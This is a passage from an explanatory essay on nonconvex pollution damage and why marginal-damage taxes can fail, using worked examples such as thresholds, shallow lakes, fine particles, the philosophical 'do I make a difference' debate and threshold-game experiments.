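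Mallory argued from the way people use water that such cases are common in practice. Drinking, fishing and food processing each become impossible above some concentration of a contaminant, and production that depends on that use then falls to zero. The number of nonconvexities could in principle be as large as the number of activities times the number of contaminants, although he conceded that this was somewhat exaggerated because several thresholds may coincide. In the case he drew, marginal damage has several peaks, and a regulator who starts from uncontrolled pollution and adjusts step by step stops at a local optimum.

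Mallory's real example comes from Ville Mercier in Quebec. In the 1960s, operators dumped toxic liquid waste in lagoons dug in sandy soil amid rich farmland. The lagoons drained almost as fast as the operators filled them. An incinerator replaced them in 1972, but the liquids had already entered the ground. In 1982, the province's environment ministry barred many farms in six municipalities, and a very large cannery, from using groundwater, so they had to find other supplies, no doubt at a much higher cost. Mallory interprets the government's closure of the lagoons as a jump to a different region of the damage curve. The case shows that damage rises sharply at a certain level of contamination, but not that gradual adjustment would have failed, since Mallory gives no figures for the cost of the damage or of controlling it.

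He was replying to a 1986 survey by P. Burrows, who doubted that external costs generally produce nonconvexities that matter. Burrows added that a locally efficient outcome may still be much better than having no policy. That is a reasonable defence of marginal-damage pricing when the economy starts with heavy pollution and gradual adjustment improves it. It doesn't apply to the all-steel economy, where the local optimum is the same as the outcome without any policy. The loss there can also be larger than the 2 in the example, because the economy remains trapped as long as laundry sells for less than 2. At a price of 1.9, the laundries could produce output worth 19 instead of the mills' 10. In general, the economy can lose almost a fraction 1 − 1/w of the best value, so the potential loss is larger when the harm is more intense.

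Separating the industries geographically can almost remove the frontier's inward curve. Suppose two valleys each have 50 units of labour, and smoke from one does not reach the other. If w is 2 and each valley makes equal amounts of both goods, they produce 8.16 units of each in total. If one valley makes only steel and the other only laundry, they produce 10 units of each. With many valleys, the combinations of specialised valleys come close to filling a straight line between all steel and all laundry, so the inward curve almost disappears from the national frontier. Arrow relied on the same averaging for small indivisibilities. The tax then has to vary by place, from 0 in the steel valleys to a high rate in the laundry valleys. If the harm reaches everyone wherever it starts, the victims cannot be separated from the source, and the frontier keeps its inward curve.

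### Whether the harm or the technology is to blame

Papandreou (2003) objected to Starrett that the nonconvexity lies in the technology and not in the externality, and the same objection applies to Baumol and Bradford. In their case, the nonconvexity comes from how strongly one activity interferes with the other.

The two-industry example supports his claim. If w is 0.5, the mills impose an external cost on the laundries, but the production set is still convex. The frontier curves inward only if w exceeds 1. This holds whoever owns the two industries, because w depends on how smoke affects washing.

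Goetz's *Land Development and Pigouvian Taxes* describes a nonconvexity within a single farm. Farmers who drain peatland can grow grass when the water table is about 50 cm below the surface, corn and small grains at up to 75 cm, and vegetables at up to 100 cm. Because deeper drainage allows more valuable crops, returns on the Swiss land in the example rise at an increasing rate with depth. Drained peat also breaks down and releases nitrogen, some of which pollutes groundwater and surface water. This pollution is an externality, but the nonconvexity comes from the opportunity to switch crops.

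If the net return to society also rises faster and faster with depth, it is best to drain as deeply as possible, as shallowly as possible, or not at all. A regulator who looks for a point where marginal damage equals marginal gain would find a poor compromise. Goetz notes that the farmer and society may both prefer the deepest drainage, in which case no tax is necessary. A tax could then do harm, because the farmer might decide the drainage system was no longer worth the investment.

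Papandreou's distinction matters for the choice of remedy, though Baumol and Oates had conceded much of it when they said that technology determines the shape of the production set. Ownership still affects which end of the frontier the economy reaches, since a single owner would produce only laundry, while separate owners with no tax produce only steel. The technology creates two local optima, and the market fails to reach the better one because of the externality.

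### Several outcomes at one tax rate

A regulator who knew the right tax could solve the problem in the steel and laundry economy. In some other economies even the right tax is not enough, and this can happen without a nonconvexity. Anderson and Duanmu (2023), in *General Equilibrium Theory for Climate Change*, studied emission taxes in a model that covers all markets at once. An equilibrium in such a model is a set of prices and plans at which everyone does the best they can and all the plans are compatible.

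In one of their examples, a single consumer owns 1 unit of coal. A power company turns each unit of coal into 1 unit of electricity and 1 unit of carbon dioxide. A capture company can remove 2 units of carbon dioxide for every unit of electricity it uses. The consumer's welfare is the electricity left to consume minus v²/2, where v is net emissions. The production sets and the damage function are convex.

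Burning all the coal and capturing 1 − v units of carbon dioxide leaves (1 + v)/2 units of electricity. Welfare is therefore

(1 + v)/2 − v²/2,

which is highest at v = 1/2. Marginal damage there is worth half a unit of electricity. On the paper's price scale, electricity costs 1/2, so the corresponding tax is 1/4 per unit of carbon dioxide.

At that tax, the capture company's revenue equals its electricity cost however much it captures, so any level of net emissions from 0 to 1 is an equilibrium. Welfare is highest at v = 1/2, where it is 0.625, and is 0.5 at either extreme. The tax therefore allows the best outcome but does not ensure it. A lower tax makes capture unprofitable and leaves emissions at 1. At a higher tax, the company would profit on every unit and want to capture without limit, so there is no equilibrium. No tax rate can therefore guarantee emissions below 1.

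Anderson and Duanmu contrast this with the usual way of calculating an optimal tax, which Agnar Sandmo introduced into models of this kind in 1975. Sandmo and his successors compared the first-order conditions for the best outcome with those for a market equilibrium and chose the tax that made the two sets match. They did not prove that an equilibrium exists at that tax, and matching the conditions does not rule out other equilibria at the same rate.

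The trouble arises because every unit of capture uses the same amount of electricity, so the company has no reason to prefer one scale to another. When Anderson and Duanmu changed the example so that each further unit of capture needed more electricity than the last, each tax t up to 1/4 led to a single level of emissions, 1 − 4t. The best tax was 1/6, with emissions of 1/3. A little curvature removes this kind of multiplicity, whereas the steel and laundry trap remains until w or the relative prices change enough.

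A quota works better than a tax in the original example, since a quota of 1/2 makes the best outcome the only equilibrium. Their theorem shows that an equilibrium exists for every feasible quota under fairly mild conditions. It also shows that if total emissions are the only externality, making anyone better off without hurting someone else would require changing total emissions. In the published version, *Cap-and-Trade and Carbon Tax Meet Arrow–Debreu*, Anderson and Duanmu (2025) add that a single quota can be compatible with several prices.

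The existence theorem assumes that the economy's combined production set is convex, so it does not apply to the steel and laundry economy. A quota would also have to be set at the right level. When laundry sells for 1.2, limiting steel to 5 units would let the laundries produce 3.23 units, for a total value of 8.87, less than with no policy. Limiting steel to zero would yield a total value of 12.

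The best quota may also depend on who owns the emission rights. In another of their examples, two people have identical tastes and equal amounts of coal, but only one owns the power company. If the government sells the rights and splits the revenue equally, both people do best with emissions of 1/2. If the company receives the rights for free, its owner consumes all the electricity and the other person only suffers the damage. The owner then prefers emissions of 1 and the other person prefers 0, and every level in between is efficient because any change would hurt one of them. A regulator who wants to set the price at the marginal damage of the best outcome must first decide how to share the gains.

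## Damage with thresholds and damage that flattens

In the laundry and steel examples, marginal damage fell to zero because the victims had closed. Damage can also be nonconvex while every victim stays in place, depending on how the lake or lungs that receive the pollution respond to it. Damage may jump at a threshold, follow an S-curve that steepens and then flattens, or rise by less with each added unit from the start.

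### When a crossing is an optimum

Let B(E) be the polluters' total gain from total emissions E, and D(E) the damage. Net gain, B(E) − D(E), rises with emissions as long as marginal gain exceeds marginal damage. A point where the two are equal is a local optimum if marginal damage is rising there, or falling more slowly than marginal gain. If marginal damage is falling faster, net gain increases in both directions, so the point is a local minimum.

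Nonconvex damage is therefore not enough to make a crossing a bad place to stop. Marginal damage must also fall faster than marginal gain.

The same ten firms can illustrate all three shapes. Each gains 12e − e²/2 from emitting e units. Without a tax, each emits 12 units, for total emissions of 120 and a total gain of 720. When they all emit the same amount, each firm's marginal gain is 12 − E/10, where E is total emissions.

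### A jump at a known threshold

Suppose that emissions do no harm up to a total of 100 but cause harm of 500 once the total passes 100. The best outcome is for each firm to emit 10 units, which gives a total gain of 700. A tax of 2 per unit leads firms to choose this outcome, because the marginal gain of a firm that emits 10 units is 2.

| Tax per unit | Total emissions | Firms' total gain before tax | Harm | Net gain |
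|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 720 | 500 | 220 |
| 1.9 | 101 | 701.95 | 500 | 201.95 |
| 2 | 100 | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| 2.1 | 99 | 697.95 | 0 | 697.95 |
| 3 | 90 | 675 | 0 | 675 |

A tax that is 5% too low costs society 498, while one that is 50% too high costs it 25. A regulator who knows the threshold but is unsure of the firms' gains should therefore risk setting the tax too high rather than too low.

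The regulator cannot find the figure of 2 by measuring damage. Just below the threshold, a small increase in emissions does no harm, so marginal damage is 0. It is also 0 at 101 units, because the harm has already happened. In either case, a regulator who sets the tax at measured marginal damage will remove it, and the firms will emit 120. If emissions start at 101, this raises net gain slightly, from 201.95 to 220. Returning to 100 would raise it much more, but a regulator who relies on marginal damage would have no reason to require that cut.

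Marginal damage also doesn't show whether the threshold is worth respecting. Staying within it costs the firms 20, the difference between 720 and 700. If the harm were 10 instead of 500, it would be best to ignore the threshold and emit 120, yet marginal damage would still be 0 on both sides of it. A regulator setting a price needs to know where the threshold is, whether the harm exceeds 20, and what the last unit is worth to the firms. If the regulator issues 100 tradable permits instead, trading reveals what the last unit is worth, and the permits sell for 2.

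A threshold does not always make damage nonconvex. Suppose that every unit beyond 100 does harm of 50, without limit. The best total is still 100 and the right tax is still 2, but a regulator who measures at 101 units now finds marginal damage of 50, not 0, and has a reason to return to 100. The trap in the first case exists because marginal damage returns to zero after the jump.

### An S-curve

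When damage occurs over a range of emissions, the regulator can measure its slope. Suppose the first 76 units do no harm. Marginal damage then rises by 1 per unit until it reaches 12 at 88 units, and falls by 0.5 per unit until it reaches 0 at 112 units. At that point total harm is 216, and further emissions add nothing.

Marginal gain and marginal damage are equal at three levels. At 80 units both are 4 and net gain is 632, the highest possible. At 110 units both are 1, but marginal damage is falling faster than marginal gain, so net gain is at a local minimum of 500. At 120 units both are 0 and net gain is 504. This is a local optimum and the level the firms choose without a tax.

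The Pigouvian price of 4 passes the small-change and free-choice tests. It fails the resting-point test, because a regulator who first measures marginal damage at 120 units finds none. The tax can also fall to zero from a better starting position. Suppose the tax is 2 and emissions are 100. The regulator measures marginal damage of 6 and raises the tax to 6, so the firms cut emissions to 60. The regulator now finds no marginal damage and drops the tax, and the firms go to 120 and stay there. Raising the tax only halfway, to 4, would have brought emissions to 80 in one step. From 120, however, steps of any size leave the tax at zero, because marginal damage there is zero.

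The jump is the extreme case of an S-curve. If the 500 of harm built up between 100 and 101 units, marginal damage would equal 2 somewhere just above 100. The supporting price would then equal marginal damage at the best outcome, but only a measurement within a fraction of a unit of that outcome would show this.

### A slope that falls from the start

If marginal damage is instead 8 − E/20, each unit does slightly less harm than the one before. Damage is then nonconvex at every level, but marginal-damage pricing still works. Marginal damage equals marginal gain only at 80 units, where both are 4. Because marginal damage falls half as fast as marginal gain, this is the best outcome, and a regulator who repeatedly remeasures damage will reach it.

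If marginal damage is 16 − E/5 until it reaches zero at 80 units, it equals the firms' marginal gain at 40 units, where both are 8. Net gain there is −80, which is worse than no emissions. Without a tax, the firms emit 120 units and gain 720 in total, which exceeds the total harm of 640, so 120 units is the best outcome. If the total harm were slightly larger than 720, the best outcome would be zero emissions.

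| Damage | Total emissions | Marginal gain | Marginal damage | Net gain | Kind of point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump of 500 | 100 | 2 | 0 just below | 700 | best, but not a crossing |
| Jump of 500 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 220 | local optimum |
| S-curve | 80 | 4 | 4 | 632 | best |
| S-curve | 110 | 1 | 1 | 500 | worst nearby |
| S-curve | 120 | 0 | 0 | 504 | local optimum |
| Slope falls slowly | 80 | 4 | 4 | 160 | best |
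| Slope falls fast | 0 | 12 | 16 | 0 | local optimum, but not a crossing |
| Slope falls fast | 40 | 8 | 8 | −80 | worst nearby |
| Slope falls fast | 120 | 0 | 0 | 80 | best |

In the last case, a study of any single firm would miss the problem. One firm's marginal gain falls by 1 for each unit it adds, five times as fast as marginal damage does. With the other nine firms fixed at 4 units, the best choice for the tenth is also 4. But when all ten move together, marginal gain falls by only 0.1 for each unit of total emissions, more slowly than marginal damage does. The regulator must therefore compare the slopes for all the polluters together.

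### When no price supports the best outcome

In all of these examples, as in the steel and laundry economy, some price supports the best outcome, even where the regulator cannot find that price by measuring damage. The single firm with a fixed cost showed a second kind of failure, which comes from the polluters' side and which better information does not fix.

Suppose each firm in the threshold example must also pay a fixed 52 to operate. With each firm emitting 10 units, the total gain is 700 − 520 = 180. Closing one firm and sharing the 100 units among the other nine would give about 176, so it is still best to keep all ten open. But at a tax of 2, each firm has 50 left after tax, which does not cover the 52, so they all close. They stay open only if the tax is about 1.80 or less, and each then emits at least about 10.2 units, so the total passes 100 and the harm strikes. Therefore, no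 tax per unit leads to ten firms emitting 10 units each.

The fixed cost does not change the damage function. A regulator who has trouble with the price therefore has to ask whether the shape of the damage or the shape of the polluters' gains is causing it, because better estimates help only if the damage is the cause.

### Shallow lakes

Shallow lakes are a well-studied case of a threshold. Fertiliser and waste water bring in phosphorus, which feeds algae. The algae block the light and kill the plants on the lake bed. The water fleas that lived among those plants and ate the algae then disappear. Janse, de Senerpont Domis and colleagues, in *Critical phosphorus loading of different types of shallow lakes*, used an ecosystem model called PCLake to estimate the critical load for different lakes. They describe a clear state and a turbid state, with a possible switch from clear to turbid once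 the load exceeds the critical value.

Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, added the benefits of farming to a standard lake model. If a is the amount of phosphorus entering the lake and x is the amount in the algae, a lake in balance satisfies

a = 0.6x − x²/(x² + 1).

The last term is the phosphorus that the lake releases from within, and it follows an S-curve. Welfare is ln a − cx², where c is the weight people give to a clean lake. If c is 1, the best load is about 0.1, which keeps the lake clear. At a load of 0.1021 the lake flips, and in the equation x jumps from about 0.41 to 1.02, which makes the harm, x², about six times as large.

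Marginal damage rises steeply just before the lake flips, so it crosses marginal gain at the best outcome, where both are about 10. But if users ignored the harm and responded only to a price on phosphorus, a price a little more than 2% too low would flip the lake.

A flip is not always a mistake. Mäler and colleagues found that if c is 0.36 or lower, the turbid lake is the better one, because farming is then worth more than clear water. At intermediate weights there are several crossings. They studied two communities that share the lake and ignore each other's losses, and the result is the same as for a single manager with c = 0.5. The first-order condition for such a manager has three solutions:

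| Load | Phosphorus in algae | State | Welfare | Kind of point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1012 | 0.36 | clear | −2.36 | best |
| 0.1 | 1 | turbid | −2.80 | worst nearby |
| 0.2108 | 1.51 | turbid | −2.70 | local optimum |

The lake follows the same pattern as the S-curve example. The marginal gain from phosphorus is about 9.9 at the best point and 4.7 at the turbid optimum, so a regulator who measured damage in the turbid lake would charge less than half the right price and keep the lake turbid. Raising the price to 9.9 afterwards would not clear the lake, since the load would first have to fall to 0.0898.

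Other ecosystems may behave similarly. *The Economics of Non-Convex Ecosystems* (Dasgupta and Mäler, 2003), which introduces a collection of papers on the subject, describes the word "convexity" as "ubiquitous in economics, but absent from ecology". *Nonconvexity in Production and Cost Functions* (Briec, Kerstens and Van de Woestyne) cites a large body of empirical work on nonconvex trade-offs between environmental goods, including in forestry. *Biospheric Disruptions* (Dasgupta, 2025) traces tipping points and irreversibility to non-linearity, which Dasgupta considers ubiquitous in Earth system processes. But non-linear damage can be convex, as e²/2 is, so the prevalence of non-linearity does not show how often a marginal-damage price fails.

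### Fine particles and smog

The best evidence on damage that flattens comes from air pollution. Fine particles (PM2.5) are less than 2.5 micrometres across and raise the risk of death from heart and lung disease. Goodkind, Coggins and Marshall (2014), in *A Spatial Model of Air Pollution*, compared two curves that Krewski and colleagues estimated in 2009 from an American Cancer Society study. In the first, an extra 10 micrograms per cubic metre raises the risk of death by 6.0% at any starting level, so the curve is almost straight and slightly convex. In the second, the same increase raises the risk by 9.5% from a starting level of 5 but by 5.9% from a starting level of 10. The flattening curve fitted the differences between cities slightly better. The US Environmental Protection Agency used the nearly straight one in its 2012 analysis of a stricter standard.

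On the flattening curve, each halving of the concentration lowers the risk by 5.6%. Going from 100 to 50 micrograms therefore lowers the risk by the same proportion as going from 25 to 12.5, although the first step removes four times as much pollution. A regulator who measured marginal damage in a very dirty city would find it low.

Goodkind and colleagues simulated a region of 600 squares, each 25 km wide, with population patterned on part of the US Midwest. They ran the model 1,000 times, randomizing where the sources were and what it cost them to cut emissions. The average resident initially breathed 12.2 micrograms. The table gives the median results when each source cut its emissions by the best amount.

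| | Nearly straight curve | Flattening curve |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in emissions | 22% | 38% |
| Average concentration afterwards | 10.0 | 8.6 |
| Deaths avoided per year | 4,000 | 8,950 |
| Median marginal damage per ton | $34,700 | $55,100 |
| Net benefit | $13 billion | $26 billion |

The flattening curve justifies a stricter policy because each further cut in emissions does more good than the one before. Goodkind and colleagues noted that this could create a nonconvexity, but judged the risk in their model to be very small because the marginal cost of a source's own cuts probably rises faster than the marginal benefit.

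That comparison is incomplete for the same reason as in the ten-firm example. On the flattening curve, a cut at one source makes cuts at the others more valuable, so the two curves should be compared with all the sources cutting together. A rough calculation from the model's average figures suggests that the conclusion still holds. At the best outcome, the marginal cost of cutting at all sources together rises about three times as fast as the marginal benefit, so the region resembles the case in which the slope of damage falls slowly.

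Their method of computing the best outcome supports this. They taxed each source at its measured marginal damage, let the sources respond, then measured again and repeated the process. It converged, and in 20 trial runs on a smaller map it came within 0.002% of a direct solution. The direct solution relies on the same first-order conditions, so the match alone does not rule out a better outcome elsewhere.

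A single tax rate for the whole region produced a smaller net benefit than taxes that varied by source. With the flattening curve, the net benefit was $20.8 billion, compared with $26.5 billion for the varied taxes. The single rate also fell short with the nearly straight curve, at $9.6 billion compared with $12.8 billion. Most of this loss arises because a ton emitted near a large population does more harm, which a single rate doesn't reflect.

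Goodkind and colleagues had little doubt that the curve flattens at very high concentrations. They had few data at very low concentrations and allowed that the curve might be convex there, making it S-shaped overall. They also cited a 2005 study by Rothenberg and Rothenberg, in which a flattening curve fitted the effect of lead on children's IQ much better than a straight line did. Using that curve raised the estimated benefit of the fall in US lead exposure by a factor of 2.2.

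Marshall, Apte and colleagues, in *Blue Skies Bluer?*, note that analysts generally assume damage rises in a straight line with PM2.5 in the United States. Pope, Lefler and colleagues (2019), who studied US adults in *Mortality Risk and Fine Particulate Air Pollution in a Large, Representative Cohort*, still described the size and shape of the relationship as a matter of debate. Comparing people in clean and dirty cities is a weak test because the cities also differ in other ways. Molitor, in *A Causal Concentration-Response Function for Air Pollution*, instead estimates the curve from wildfire smoke, using satellite records of daily smoke plumes over the entire United States from 2007 to 2017. Where smoke drifts has little to do with cities' other characteristics, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the particles.

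Smog raises a similar problem because nitrogen oxides help form ozone in sunlight but also destroy it near where they are emitted. The first cuts in a heavily polluted city may therefore barely lower ozone, or even raise it. *The policy implications of non-convex environmental damages* (Repetto, 1987) uses smog control as its case study.

### A curiosity or a dilemma

Burrows asked in the title of his 1986 survey whether this kind of nonconvexity was a "theoretical curio or policy dilemma". He doubted that external costs generally produce "relevant" nonconvexities, but there was little evidence either way at the time. In a 1988 reply, Mallory complained that nobody had filled the empirical gap that Page and Ferejohn had pointed out in 1974.

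Burrows's word "relevant" matters because nonconvex damage does not always mislead a regulator. Evidence of such damage has accumulated since then, but the particle results show that damage can flatten without causing a problem if the marginal cost of cutting emissions rises quickly enough. If that marginal cost were roughly constant, the same damage curve would make the point where marginal damage equals marginal cost worse than any point near it, with a higher total of damage and cleanup costs. Whether a regulator is misled therefore depends on cleanup costs as much as on damage, and studies of health or ecology alone cannot settle it.

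His defence of locally efficient outcomes is right for the particle model, where repeated measurement starting from uncontrolled pollution leads to a large gain. It is partly right for the turbid lake, where a price of 4.7 limits the load but a clear lake would be better. It fails for the ten firms with a jump or an S-curve, as it did for the all-steel economy.

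## Expected harm when the threshold's location is unknown

In the example of ten firms and a known threshold, marginal damage was zero on both sides of the jump, so measuring it did not help the regulator set a tax. Regulators seldom know exactly where a threshold lies. When they don't, each extra unit of emissions slightly raises the chance of harm, and they can put a price on that added risk.

Let L be the loss from crossing the threshold and F(E) the probability that total emissions of E have crossed it. Expected damage is L × F(E). Its slope is L × f(E), where f(E) is the probability density, or the chance per unit of emissions that the threshold lies near E.

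Suppose the loss is still 500, but the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150 units. Each unit in that range raises the chance of harm by one percentage point, so expected marginal damage is 1% of 500, or 5. The firms' gains are the same as before, so a firm that pays 5 per unit emits 7.

| Each firm emits | Total emissions | Firms' total gain | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Expected net gain |
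|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 475 | 0% | 0 | 475 |
| 7 | 70 | 595 | 20% | 100 | 495 |
| 10 | 100 | 700 | 50% | 250 | 450 |
| 12 | 120 | 720 | 70% | 350 | 370 |

The price of 5 passes all three tests. No small change from 70 units improves the outcome, each firm keeps 24.5 after tax and so prefers 7 units to none, and 70 is the only total at which marginal gain equals expected marginal damage. A regulator who starts from the untaxed 120 units calculates a marginal damage of 5, sets the tax at 5 and reaches the best outcome in one step. This is the strongest defence of marginal pricing under thresholds, and it doesn't require knowing the threshold's true location.

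The best outcome still carries a one in five chance of losing 500. Cutting emissions to 50 would remove that risk but would cost the firms 120 to avoid an expected harm of 100. The comparison assumes society cares only about the average result. If a loss of 500 would be ruinous, society should pay more to avoid it, and the price should be higher.

Nobody will observe a marginal damage of 5, because the harm happens either in full or not at all, so the regulator has to calculate the price from beliefs about the threshold. Lemoine and Traeger (2016), in *Ambiguous tipping points*, did this for the climate, using a model in which policy changes the probability of crossing a tipping point. They also allowed for people's dislike of not knowing the odds, and found that this aversion raises the optimal carbon tax.

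### Where the smoothing fails

A probability density must integrate to 1, so it can't keep rising forever. Expected damage from a single threshold therefore levels off at L or below and, like the harm to Starrett's victim, can't be convex at every level of emissions. The flat belief causes no problem only because its density doesn't drop to zero until 150, and the firms would never emit more than 120.

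Suppose instead that the regulator thinks 100 is the most likely location and that the density falls in a straight line to zero at 50 and 150. Expected marginal damage then rises from 0 at 50 units to 10 at 100 and falls back to 0 at 150, so expected damage follows an S-curve. This shape causes no problem here, because marginal damage is still 6 at 120 units and equals marginal gain only at about 73, where both are about 4.7.

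If the same shape covers only the range from 90 to 110, marginal benefit equals expected marginal damage at 90.6 units and again at 109.8, and expected marginal damage is zero at 120. Expected net gain is 676 at 90.6 units, 215 at 109.8 and 220 at 120. Uncertainty turns the jump in damage into a steep slope, but a regulator who starts at 120 and sets the price equal to marginal damage still stays there, because that price is zero.

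A flat belief over a narrow range brings back the cliff as well:

| Threshold equally likely from | Expected harm of each unit in the range | Best total emissions | Tax that leads there | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 150 | 5 | 70 | 5 | 495 |
| 75 to 125 | 10 | 75 | 4.5 | 619 |
| 90 to 110 | 25 | 90 | 3 | 675 |
| exactly 100 | – | 100 | 2 | 700 |

The tax equals expected marginal damage only in the top row. With the narrower ranges, each unit inside the range does more expected harm than it is worth to the firms, so emissions should stop at the range's lower edge. Expected marginal damage jumps at that edge from zero to 10 or 25, and the right tax lies in between. With a range from 75 to 125, a regulator who charges the calculated 10 cuts emissions to 20. Expected marginal damage is zero there, so the regulator drops the tax and emissions return to 120. For this loss and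 these firms, a range centred on 100 has to be more than about 82 units wide before the calculation gives the right price.

Experience can also reintroduce a jump in marginal expected harm. Suppose harm depends on each year's emissions, and a year at 70 units passes without harm. The regulator now knows that the threshold is not below 70. If its prior was uniform, the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 70 to 150. Units up to 70 carry no expected harm, but the next unit carries an expected harm of 500/80, or 6.25. The old tax of 5 still keeps emissions at 70. Raising it to 6.25 would cut emissions to 57.5 without reducing expected harm.

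The defence also relies on each decision being small. Under the belief that the threshold is most likely at 100 and must lie between 50 and 150, marginal damage at 75 units is 5, so a single plant that added 50 units would pay 250. But it would raise the chance of harm from 12.5% to 87.5%, which would add 375 to expected harm.

### Whether one act makes a difference

Moral philosophers have argued over the same calculation in asking whether consequentialism, the view that only results make an act right or wrong, can condemn an act that harms nobody by itself but does great harm when many people do it. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argued that it can. His main example is a shopper buying a chicken from a factory farm.

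1. The butcher orders another T chickens whenever customers have bought T, where T is some number the shopper does not know.
2. The shopper has no idea how close the day's sales are to triggering an order, so the chance that this purchase makes the difference is 1 in T.
3. If it does, another T chickens suffer. The expected effect is therefore (1/T) × T, or one chicken, whatever T is.
4. A chicken suffers more than the shopper enjoys eating it, so the purchase does more expected harm than good.

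If the butcher orders chickens in crates of 25, a purchase makes a difference only when the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, whatever the shopper's place in the queue. If 67 people buy a chicken, no single purchase changes the order, since 66 sales would also have led to two crates. If 150 people buy one, every purchase changes it, because 149 sales would have led to five crates instead of six. The 1 in 25 is the chance that the day's total is such a multiple.

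Kagan applies similar reasoning to a single unknown threshold, such as the catch at which a village's fish stock collapses. If n acts together cause a harm B, each has a 1 in n chance of triggering it, so its expected harm is B/n. This average share equals expected marginal damage only in special cases, such as the butcher's, where thresholds recur at regular intervals. For the ten firms at 70 units, expected harm averages 1.43 per unit, but the next unit adds 5.

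Step 2 assumes a uniform belief about the threshold's location, and Kagan acknowledged that this assumption can fail when the shopper knows more. If a reliable caller tells the shopper that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day and that the butcher orders in 25s, the purchase has no expected effect on chickens and is not wrong on consequentialist grounds. Kagan thought such cases were rare.

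Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argued that the expected effect of a purchase is often far below the average effect. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He will print 25,000 next month if he sells more than 18,000. Kagan's reasoning would give each buyer a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 more shirts, an expected effect of one shirt. But a buyer who has seen the sales record knows there is almost no chance of exactly 18,001 sales, so the expected effect is close to zero.

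Budolfson argued that real supply chains have similar buffers, such as unsold meat that goes to dog-food plants. These buffers can be small as long as they are reliable. He also objected to step 3. Even if one purchase raised the price of cattle by a cent, ranchers who had already decided to raise cattle would still raise about as many as they could afford, so the effect would be much too small to make up for its improbability.

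Budolfson's shopper corresponds to a point in the ten-firm example where the threshold's probability density is close to zero. Expected marginal damage there is also close to zero, and so would be a Pigouvian price based on it.

Julia Nefsky, another critic of Kagan, has drawn on Budolfson's buffers. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), a blog post by the philosopher Richard Chappell, describes her as holding that the disputed cases offer either a tiny chance of making a difference or a chance of making only a tiny one. She doesn't conclude that individual choices are pointless. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023), she argued that any good account has to show how a single choice matters through its influence on the outcome.

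Chappell replied in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) that if buffers make one person's restraint pointless, they make the group's restraint pointless too, so the individual and collective verdicts agree. This is true if the buffer could absorb anything the group might do, but not for the ten firms when they emit 120 units and the threshold is known to be 100. If one firm closed, emissions would still be 108, but if all ten cut 2 units each, net gain would rise by 480.

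Hedden gives the fullest reply to Budolfson in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*. He argued that buffers move thresholds further apart but do not remove them, so a purchase is less likely to trigger a change, but any change it does trigger is larger. Lower profits this year may also lead some ranchers to leave the business, so effects that look negligible in one season may be large over many years. Most importantly, people can know that buffers exist without knowing where the thresholds lie. Richard's customers have his sales figures and his printing rule, but even an industry expert could not locate the thresholds in the world chicken market.

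Hedden conceded that argument alone cannot settle the matter, since the right probabilities depend on the evidence. He also identified a case in which the buyer's ignorance would not help Kagan. If the seller deliberately sets up production so that demand never comes near a threshold, a buyer who knows neither sales nor thresholds might still expect them to be far apart. He saw little reason to expect this in a market with many independent producers. Elections are different because polls show voters roughly how close the result will be.

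*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* discusses the election case for a voter in a state where one candidate has a better than 99% chance of winning. It proposes evidential decision theory, which favours the act that would be the best evidence of a good outcome. Voting is evidence that similar people will vote too, and together their votes may matter. A regulator doesn't need this argument, because a tax changes what all the firms do at once.

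The dispute is also about whether every such case has a threshold. Kagan considered a thousand people who each flip a switch that raises the current through a victim by an amount too small to feel. The victim reports no pain when no switches are flipped and agony when all of them are, so the report must change at some switch. Hedden reports Nefsky's objection that this simply dismisses the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Hedden answers that two states may differ in pain even if the victim can't tell them apart. If each state were exactly as painful as the one before it, the last would be as painless as the first. On this view, at least one switch adds to the pain.

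Nye defends appeals to expected consequences against objections, including Nefsky's. Aylsworth and Pham argue in *Consequentialism, Collective Action, and Causal Impotence* that such appeals cannot support categorical prescriptions.

Hedden's case against Budolfson is persuasive for a shopper who knows little, and Budolfson is right wherever people have good data on both the threshold and the total. For pricing, the disagreement is about the height of the probability density at the current level, which is a factual question. Setting a price also requires a more exact answer than reaching a moral verdict does. Hedden points out that if a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating 100 chickens, buying one is wrong even if it adds only about 0.01 chickens to production. But a tax that assumed one extra chicken per purchase would be a hundred times too high if the true figure were 0.01.

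### Experiments with known and unknown thresholds

The smoothing that helps a regulator can make voluntary cooperation harder. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this in a laboratory game for *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). The players were 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of four versions of the game.

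Each player could buy ten poker chips for the group at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Each of the ten members received €0.05 for every chip bought. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15. Before choosing what to contribute, players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

In the basic version the group needed 150 chips. In a second version the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20, and in a third the group could need anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. A fourth version had both uncertainties. A spinning wheel determined the unknown values at the end.

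With a known threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss, and in each of the two that failed, one player contributed far less than promised. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not hurt these groups, since all ten that faced it succeeded. With an unknown threshold, 16 of 20 groups contributed so little that the loss was certain. The other four faced at least an 80% chance of the loss, and all four suffered it. Groups facing only an uncertain threshold proposed 166 chips on average but contributed 77.

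The incentives explain the difference. If a group is set to contribute exactly the 150 chips it needs, a player who holds back one €1 chip saves €0.95, net of the lost €0.05, but triggers the full €15 loss. Barrett described this in a theoretical paper as a case where "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". When the threshold is uncertain, holding back one chip only raises the chance of the loss. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range R chips wide, and the group is set to contribute just enough to cover the range, holding back one chip raises the player's expected loss by €15/R. Contributing that chip is worthwhile only if 15/R is at least 0.95, so the range can be at most about 15.8 chips wide.

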